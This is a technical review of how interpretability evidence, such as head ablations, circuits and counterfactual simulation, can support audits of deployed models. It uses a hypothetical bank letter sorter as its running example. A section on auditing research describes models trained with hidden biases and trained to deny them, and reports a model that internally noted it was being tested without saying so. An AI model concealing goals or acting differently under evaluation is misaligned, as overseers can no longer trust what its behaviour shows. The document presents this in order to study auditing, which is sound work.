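| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, even though the two separate circuits were almost useless on each other's task. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit therefore contained two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high scores alone.

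The same thing happened in all ten model and task-pair combinations that the researchers tested with their main search method, and in seven of the nine they tested with a cruder one. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the box task, so it mostly captured addition. Mixing doesn't always occur, but it is a risk that faithfulness scores don't reveal.

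If the developer pooled English, Polish and Spanish letters, the resulting circuit might work well on all three. That would improve on a circuit found on English letters alone. But the auditor couldn't infer that the sorter has one mechanism for names that would also cover Urdu. The circuit might contain three separate mechanisms, and the sorter could use a fourth for Urdu.

A circuit search over pooled data may also recover only part of a mechanism that few of the examples use, as Rai and colleagues warn. When they varied the mixture for GPT-2 small, the circuit from the pooled data reached 88% of the score of a dedicated indirect object identification (IOI) circuit once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%.

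The overall score gives little protection against this. Chen and colleagues reason that a circuit faithful on a whole distribution is also faithful, to the same tolerance, on any subset of it. This holds only if the tolerance applies to every input, because the average error can be low even when the error on a few Polish letters is large.

### Grouping inputs before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by how the model seems to process them, then finding a circuit for each group. Their version works as follows:

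1. Estimate the importance of every connection for each example separately.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per example and sort the examples into clusters with similar numbers.
4. Search for a circuit in each cluster.

The method clusters examples without using task or variant labels. In all three models, it separated mixtures of different tasks into clusters that each contained examples of only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, all the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the box examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random grouping.

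The circuits found in those clusters were less clearly distinct. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups of the same size also showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The method also required the number of variants within each task as an input, because the automatic rule typically produced about ten clusters for only two or three variants.

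An auditor could use the method as a warning system. If a sample of Polish letters formed its own cluster, that would be a good reason to test them separately. If they mixed with the English letters, the auditor could be only slightly more confident, because the method often missed subtler differences. The importance estimates also require each letter to have a partner with the same number of tokens, so the auditor would have to choose replacement names that keep the lengths equal. This may be awkward when the tokenizer splits Polish names into many pieces.

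Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new example to an existing cluster. This is a larger gap in the method for systems in use, because without an assignment rule the auditor can't determine which circuit, if any, applies to a new letter.

### Overlap and transfer

These failures seem to conflict with Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each worked on both kinds of word. The results are compatible if two circuits count as the same when each works on the other's inputs, regardless of how many connections they share.

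In the 8-billion-parameter model, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of 0.36, and each did as well on the other's task as that task's own circuit. The model's IOI circuits for names and for labels had a slightly higher overlap, 0.38, but each fell short by 0.10 to 0.14 on the other's prompts. An auditor who looked only at overlap would have treated the two pairs alike.

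Overlap also predicted transfer poorly across the whole set of pairs. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data overlapped by only 0.58. Overlap was more informative within the box task, where it fell steadily as the positions moved further apart.

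Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity between circuits for different sentence templates as a rough measure of confidence that an intervention will work on new templates. The addition example suggests that an intervention can still work when similarity is low, and the one-way transfers suggest that moderate similarity is only weak evidence that it will work. If the auditor has examples of the new template, running the circuit on them is a more direct check.

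Only some changes to the input affect the mechanism. Word frequency made no reliable difference to copying, and in sequence completion, a similar kind of task, all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions. Replacing names with labels, or moving the relevant object to the end of a list, did make a difference. Nobody has a rule for predicting which changes will matter. Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. That definition would depend on the model, and an auditor would have to run tests to find where a task ends.

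Makou and colleagues attributed the one-way transfer in their experiments to differences in circuit size. Rai and colleagues also found one-way transfer, but they gave every circuit the same share of the connections, so size can't explain their results. They suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that two separate mechanisms may share some parts.

### A vote among subsamples

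*Certified Circuits* takes a different approach to the problem. The researchers behind it suspect that circuits transfer poorly because the search picks up accidents of the discovery data. They keep only the components that the search would still choose if someone changed a few examples. Their procedure can be added to any search method:

1. Delete each discovery example with a fixed probability, p, and run the search on the rest.
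2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Certify a component as "in" if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as "out" if the search omits it in more than a share τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components certified for inclusion. The vote shares are estimates, so a component's share must exceed the threshold by a margin large enough for the certificate to hold with 99.9% confidence.

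The certificate applies to any change to the discovery data of up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.9, this gives log(0.55) / log(0.9) = 5.67, so the radius is 5.

An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. Each run deletes each example with probability 0.9, so if someone edits five examples, all five disappear with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The edits can therefore change at most 41% of the votes. A component that started with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 54%, which is still a majority. With six edits, up to 47% of the votes could change, and the component might drop to 48%.

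This argument guarantees a majority, which is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem that a certified decision stays the same after the edits. A component that fell from 96% to 55% would no longer pass the 95% threshold, so a fresh run of the procedure would abstain on it. The proof supports the weaker claim that a component certified as "in" can't become certified as "out", or vice versa.

A larger radius requires deleting more of the data. For images, the researchers used 50 discovery images per class and a deletion rate of 0.6, which left about 20 images per run and gave a radius of only 1. For GPT-2 small, they reached radii of up to 59 by deleting 99% of 100 prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average. Tests with up to 1,000 images per class showed that large radii can also work for images with enough data.

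### Results on shifted images

The researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in an image classifier and tested them on four collections of different images. They zeroed everything outside the circuit and measured how often the remaining network named the right class. For each method, they report the best accuracy over all circuit sizes:

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
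|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the source of the discovery data | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses, settings and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O, objects from outside the usual classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also 15% to 52% smaller than the ordinary ones. A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did less well, so the improvement came partly from the strict threshold and not only from averaging.

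These gains are large but poor evidence about the deployed model. The researchers tested each class's circuit only on images assigned to that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuit was right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, so an auditor who used the circuit to predict the model's answers would be wrong on at least 87% of the images. The circuit may have captured what crocodiles look like, but the bank's auditor wants to know what the sorter does, including its mistakes.

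The size of the improvement also varied. With neurons scored by rank instead of relevance, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 24% to 28%. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on any of the five collections.

The researchers also tested more directly whether the mechanism is stable by repeating the search on the shifted images and comparing the result with the original circuit. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, especially on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV. The exception was ImageNet-O, where overlap varied widely under both methods, although accuracy had still improved. The researchers suggest that the model may process some classes differently when the objects are anomalous. This is only a hint, because overlap is only loosely related to function in language models.

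### What the certificate leaves out

An auditor may most need to see the components on which the procedure abstains. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the abstained neurons responded to hands and wrists. Leaving out the abstained neurons made the circuit better at recognising watches. But the full model still contains them, and an audit is supposed to find reliance on improper cues such as wrists.

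The bank faces the same difficulty with rare letters. Suppose the developer has 1,000 letters, of which five are joint letters, and one head matters only for those five. With a deletion rate of 0.9, at least one joint letter survives in 41% of the runs. If the search selects the head in exactly those runs, the head gets 41% of the votes, so the procedure abstains on it and leaves it out of the certified circuit. An auditor who receives such a circuit should also ask for the list of abstained components.

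The certificate also covers edits to the discovery data, not the inputs the system receives in use. The theorem doesn't imply that a certified circuit will reproduce the model's behavior on even a single Polish letter. The improvements on shifted images were measured on particular collections, and the certificate doesn't justify extending them to other populations.

Stability can even make it harder for the auditor to detect components that matter for new inputs. With a radius of 5, adding five Polish letters to the discovery data can't change a component from certified out to certified in, even if the sorter depends on that component for every Polish letter. If Polish letters made up a fifth of the bank's post, a matching set of 1,000 discovery letters would differ from an all-English one by 200 substitutions. Covering that many edits at the same threshold would require a deletion rate of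 about 99.7%, leaving about three letters per search run.

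## Whether internal mechanisms predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Although circuits often fail to transfer, a model's internals may still help an auditor predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The best argument is that a model which solves a task by a general rule should keep solving it when irrelevant details change, as long as it still applies the rule. A right answer doesn't show whether the model applied the rule or guessed, but an auditor with access to the internals may be able to check. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, and their results are probably the best evidence for it.

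### Swapping part of an activation

A model may store a piece of information as a pattern across many numbers, so overriding a whole component would also change other information. A subspace intervention changes an activation only along chosen directions.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the model stores some variable as their sum. The activation is (2, 6) on one prompt, the base, and (8, 4) on another, the source. Swapping only the sum gives (4, 8). This has the source's sum of 12, while the second number is still 4 higher than the first, as in the base. In general,

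new activation = base − P(base) + P(source),

where P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions.

Researchers don't know these directions in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them from a hypothesis about the steps the model takes to solve the task. The hypothesis implies what the model should output after each swap, and DAS adjusts the directions until the model's actual outputs match as often as possible.

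For IOI, the hypothesis was that the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position. Huang and colleagues located this position variable in a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream, around layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues used such variables to predict whether a model's answers are right. Their main method is counterfactual simulation, which works as follows on IOI:

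1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. These form the verified set.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, such as one with Chinese names, and note whether it answers with the first or the second name.
3. Copy the position variable from the new prompt into the model while it processes a verified prompt. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name, it should now output the verified prompt's first name.
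4. Repeat this with other verified prompts. The score is the share of them on which the model outputs the expected name.

If the model outputs the expected name on 18 of 20 verified prompts, the score is 0.9 and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. A score of 0.55 suggests that the variable had no clear value, so the model probably reached its answer in some other way. A wrong answer can still get a high score if the variable clearly holds the wrong position. Huang and colleagues also allow researchers to work out the expected position from the new prompt, but researchers who can do that already know the right answer.

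Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps once DAS has located the variable. The researcher trains a classifier on the variable's values in the verified set to give probabilities for "first" and "second". The score for a new prompt is the higher of the two. A score of 0.97 means the variable clearly resembles one of its usual values, while 0.55 means it lies close to the boundary between them.

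### Predictions under ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. Besides IOI, they used four tasks:

- PriceTag asks whether a price lies between two bounds.
- RAVEL asks which country a city is in.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP tells the model not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books, then asks it which book a passage comes from.

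They changed each task's prompts in two ways, which gave ten distribution shifts. For comparison, they also tried to predict whether the model's answers were right from its confidence (the probability it gave to its own output) and from probes. A probe is a classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, whether or not those activations affect the output.

The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. These are the results for one change to each task:

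| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe at the prompt's last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, different currency symbol | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, prompt in Japanese | 90% to 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
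| MMLU, extra option stating that A is correct | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% to 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent.

Counterfactual simulation had its largest advantage on PriceTag prompts with a changed currency symbol, where it scored 0.856 against the probe's 0.627. On ordinary PriceTag prompts, the probe had scored higher, 0.955 against 0.907, so an auditor who chose between the two methods using familiar prompts would have picked the one that did worse after the change.

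Counterfactual simulation also remained about as predictive as the shift grew. Huang and colleagues put two example cities from a single country at the start of each RAVEL prompt. When they changed the examples from Vietnamese to Surinamese cities, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. The AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation went from 0.932 to 0.931.

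### What the method requires

Counterfactual simulation requires a known mechanism. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research, and the gains in the table are small for MMLU and UnlearnHP, whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand. Huang and colleagues didn't run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required, so its value for frontier systems is unknown.

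The task also has to stay the same. Huang and colleagues changed only details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol. If the bank adopted a new definition of financial hardship, the sorter could apply its old rule perfectly and still put letters in the wrong queue.

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes a flag look more reliable than it would be in use. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In a balanced test, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model makes 90 mistakes in 1,000 answers, the check flags 72 mistakes and 182 right answers, so only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on this balance, but it compares scores only within one test set, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on English letters would work on Polish ones.

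The bank's developer tested the eight heads once and wants the result to cover letters that nobody has seen. Counterfactual simulation also supports a different kind of claim, because it checks at run time whether a known mechanism is operating on an input that has already arrived. The bank could use it as a monitor and send low-scoring letters to a member of staff. An auditor could test how well the monitor works, but could not use it to certify in advance that Polish letters will cause no trouble. It also wouldn't show whether a customer's name had influenced the sorting, because it predicts whether an answer is right.

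### Whether a swap can create the effect it measures

Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that subspace interventions, too, can switch on pathways that are dormant in normal use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, restate the objection with a network that copies a number from input to output through three hidden units:

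| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, with the sum of units 1 and 2 swapped in from the run on 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only unit 3 copies the input to the output, because unit 1 has no effect on the output and unit 2 is always 0 in normal use. But after the swap, the output is 5, as if the sum of units 1 and 2 had carried the input.

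Wu and colleagues reply that this is a fact about how networks represent information and shouldn't count as an illusion. Activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that carries a variable will often include some of that variation. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test for misleading directions, which removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and repeats the swap with the rest. According to Wu and colleagues, unit 3 would fail this test even though it does all the copying, because the output would rise only to 1.8.

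That figure depends on whether the direction's length is restored after part of it is removed, which Wu and colleagues didn't do before the swap. Restoring the length brings the output to 5 for both unit 3 and the misleading sum of units 1 and 2, while leaving it shortened keeps both outputs well below 5. The test can't distinguish the two in this network either way, which counts against the test but doesn't resolve the original concern.

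Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the logit difference changed. Wu and colleagues regard such a low success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report rates of around 85% in their own work on another model and task.

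The objection still matters to an auditor if the claim is about what the model does in normal use, because good predictions don't establish such a claim. In the copying network, the sum of units 1 and 2 always equals the input, so the sum predicts the output perfectly without helping to produce it.

### Predictive patterns that don't support the behaviour

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, so ")(" is valid only under the counting rule. Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on new strings where the rules disagreed, some models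 followed one rule and some the other.

Li and colleagues tried to use a model's attention patterns on familiar strings alone to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. In some heads, attention distinguished positions where the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. Among both two-layer and three-layer models, those with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. The researchers found a comparable signal in 79 models that turn English statements into questions.

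They then ablated the attention patterns by making every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. Some of the predictive heads had consistently attended to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply it. In other predictive heads, this preference depended on whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones at the end of the string. Models with these heads followed the rule more often after the ablation, so the attention pattern had interfered with the rule even though it predicted it. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect on behaviour on new sentences.

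A variable can be causally important without being a good predictor of correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that swapping certain variables in early layers reliably changed the output, but the same variables were poor predictors of whether the model answered correctly. This is probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to give the right answer.

Ablations on familiar inputs may also reveal little about unfamiliar ones. In the bracket models, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms may compensate for the removal on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

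A few one-layer models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. The researchers think the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. An auditor who tested the models only on familiar strings could miss the rule, however many behavioural tests they ran.

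Predictive patterns would be hard to use in an audit. Li and colleagues could identify them because they had hundreds of models and knew how each behaved on the new strings, whereas the bank has one letter sorter. The developer could train and compare many copies of a model that small, but this would be far too expensive for a frontier model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that single heads may have less distinct roles in larger models.

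### Pando and the value of access to internals

An auditor who can already query a model needs to know how much more they would learn from access to its internals. Comparing audits with and without that access can be misleading if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model to explain itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten input fields. For example, a rule might approve a car purchase based on the car's colour and age.

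The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their rule accurately, a third to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant fields, and a third to give none. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, the same ten whichever tool it used, and then had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, accurate explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
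|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model wrote when asked to explain | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were accurate, reading them worked best. When they were missing or false, gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Relevance patching, which modifies the gradient calculation, helped most. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that researchers can try to label, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did circuit tracing, although its results are the most similar to the circuits that the bank's developer might report.

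Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores the methods gave to individual fields. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the field was part of the rule, and only 3% on which field it was. With the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into predictions of the next word, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly showed which fields the model had read, whereas an auditor wants to know which ones affected the decision.

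Even the successful methods added little beyond what more behavioural testing could provide. Relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points when there were only three decisions to learn from and explanations were missing or false, but the advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and had no access to internals scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about as well as plain gradients.

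Internals were more useful for identifying which fields mattered. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. Identifying fields is closer to the bank's question of whether the sorter uses customers' names. However, the test inputs came from the same population as the ten examples, so Pando doesn't test whether the advantage holds under distribution shift.

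### Finding hidden behaviours

Auditors may also want to use internal evidence to discover behaviours that nobody has thought to test for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured such discovery using 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version with various tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

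The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used another model to generate many varied prompts and needed no access to activations or weights.

The effect of white-box tools, which read or alter activations, depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on targets trained with examples of the behaviour instead. Where the training also penalised confessions directly, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than agents without them. An auditor usually can't know which of these targets a real model resembles.

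White-box tools helped in particular cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts when it only chatted with the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because the features pointed to regulation as a topic to ask about. But two of the tools that generated prompts each led to 15 successes.

Some failures were due to the agent, which sometimes had relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis, or followed a false lead from a noisy tool. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weak by the standards of December 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may make better use of the tools. None of the white-box tools in AuditBench ablated components, so its results are only indirect evidence about the kind of finding the bank's developer reports.

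Newer interpretability tools may do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On an automated auditing test with a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions outperformed agents using other methods. Anthropic also used the descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model represented internally that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

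### Internal tools in use at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely by breaking them into components. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

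One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This strengthens the case for internal evidence, because people who read only the models' outputs may miss more problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Outside auditors usually have less access to a model than its developer does, so they have even less reason to base a conclusion on such a tool alone.

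## What an auditor must verify before relying on an ablation

Before relying on the developer's ablation of eight heads, the auditor has to check the five premises that connect it to the deployed sorter. The auditor should first check that the model under audit is the model in use, because the other checks are useless if it is the wrong model. A matching version number is not enough, so the auditor has to identify the exact weights, their numerical precision, any later training, the prompt or template around each letter, and the filters and tools that handle the letter before and after the sorter.

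### Whether a finding survives an update

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can leave the important components much the same while changing how they connect. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on mathematical tasks it had been bad at and searched for a circuit at each stage. On three of the tasks, the circuit's connections changed at two to three times the rate of its components. After an update, a list of heads might therefore still look right even if a diagram of their connections is out of date.

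Attention heads seem to be especially affected. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning. The importance of individual connections shifted considerably, even on a task the model already did well, and it shifted more for attention than for MLP layers. Their measure sums every change in the scores, so it includes some noise. But on arithmetic, training only the 800 weight matrices in the original circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones. Choosing the matrices from a circuit found after fine-tuning worked better.

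*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested whether a circuit found in one version of a model still works in another. It examined how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it, comparing two base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Circuits made up of 5% of a model's connections shared about 65% of those connections across versions. With low numbers in the prompt, the base Llama circuit had a faithfulness of 0.166 in the instruction-tuned model, whose own circuit scored 0.408. For Qwen, the instruction-tuned circuit scored 0.291 in the base model, whose own circuit scored 0.917. With high numbers, circuits often transferred well. Instruction tuning is a large update, and a smaller one might disrupt circuits less, but an auditor would have had little warning of these failures from the proportion of shared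 connections.

Retraining from scratch is even more disruptive. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the same architecture trained from different random starting points and found that heads in the middle layers differed most between copies. The third head in layer 7 of a retrained sorter may therefore be unrelated to the head in the same position in the old one.

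Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run, by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) or deleting some of them (pruning). Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) used a deliberately crude method to quantise ten of the heads that retrieve the right name in a 410-million-parameter model. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54 because other parts compensated. A compressed model can keep most of its performance even when its components contribute quite differently.

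Compensation was weaker in larger models. When Gupta and colleagues ablated heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model lost nothing, while a 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.38 logits. So even if compression was harmless in a small model, an auditor can't assume it is harmless in a large one.

Other evidence on quantisation is mixed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that storing weights in 4 or 8 bits barely changed the number of inactive neurons. But that is a coarse measure, and Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which 7-bit quantisation degraded 18.7% of a model's active features while its average prediction error fell. The effect also varies between architectures. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), the correlation between one method's input attributions before and after 4-bit quantisation was 0.98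 in one image classifier and 0.28 in another. The auditor can avoid guessing by running the ablations on the compressed copy in use.

### Confirming which model is in use

The bank's auditor can compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the file on the production server. The auditor should do the same for the tokenizer, the letter template and the configuration files.

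An outsider who can only send queries has to rely on statistics. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a statistical test to compare answers from commercial services with answers from the published weights of four Llama models. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services gave detectably different answers. Across a range of simulated changes to a model, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with an average of ten samples per prompt.

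Serving software can alter outputs even when the weights and settings are the same, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes, so a difference in outputs doesn't prove that the weights have changed. Matching outputs don't prove that the weights are unchanged either, because a provider may substitute a cheaper model for only some queries or evade benchmarks, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test queries and send them to the original model, so newer tests use ordinary prompts. Even a perfect match in outputs wouldn't be enough to rely on an ablation finding, since two models can give the same answers through different components.

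Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement of what they loaded there. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such processors to link the hash of a model, or of its quantised copy, to an audit result and then to each answer the model gives. In principle, the audit result could include ablations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cautions that this kind of evidence depends on how well the hardware works, how current the reference list of approved software is, and how far the auditor trusts the manufacturer.

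### When to repeat the ablations

Owusu and colleagues advise checking interventions again after further training. For the bank, a reasonable set of rules would be:

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning | All the ablations, on the new weights |
| Retraining from a new random start | The search for components, then all the ablations |
| New serving software with the same weights | A fixed sample of ablations, and the rest if the results differ by more than rounding error |
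| New prompt, letter template or translation step | The ablations, on letters in their new form |
| New output filter or routing rule | Name swaps through the whole system |
| New tool or database lookup | Name swaps through the whole system, plus the ablations if the sorter's input changes |

A quick comparison of two versions can help the auditor decide where to look first. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) subtracts one version's input attributions from the other's. Across 45 pairs of small classical models, some trivial changes in settings left the ten most important features identical, while more basic changes, such as allowing deeper decision trees, could shift the attributions substantially. The experiments didn't cover components of neural networks, so a small difference between two versions of the sorter wouldn't justify skipping the ablations.

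### Eight checks on the evidence

Once the auditor has identified the model, the remaining checks concern the ablation itself.

| What the auditor does | Result that counts against the claim | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes down the claim, the letters it covers, the measure and the acceptable limits before running anything | The claim holds only if someone changes one of these afterwards | All that follow |
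| 2. Records exactly how the developer ablated the heads, and repeats the test with other replacement values | The remaining name effect exceeds the limit under another reasonable replacement | 2: the ablation shows what the heads normally do |
| 3. Ablates random sets of eight heads, and the best set found without using the developer's eight | Another set reduces the name effect about as much | 3: the evidence singles out these heads |
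| 4. Repeats the search on resampled letters and with other settings | Listed heads often drop out, or unlisted heads keep appearing | 3 |
| 5. Ablates each remaining head while the eight are missing | A head matters much more than it did before | 2 |
| 6. Bounds a high percentile and reads the worst letters | Some letters exceed the limit although the average doesn't | 4: the claim holds for individual letters |
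| 7. Samples letters from the deployment logs by language, layout and type of customer | Any group exceeds the limit | 5: the result carries over to letters in use |
| 8. Spends the same budget on behavioural tests | The ablations add nothing to what those tests find | None; this tests whether the ablations are worth their cost |

Comparing the developer's heads with random sets of heads is a weak test. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100, although many of the circuits were interchangeable. The auditor therefore also needs to compare the developer's heads with the best alternative found by a search that excludes them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues prove that such alternatives must exist under certain conditions. A large network has far more possible circuits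 of a given size than it has distinguishable effects on the output, so some circuits with almost nothing in common must have nearly the same effect.

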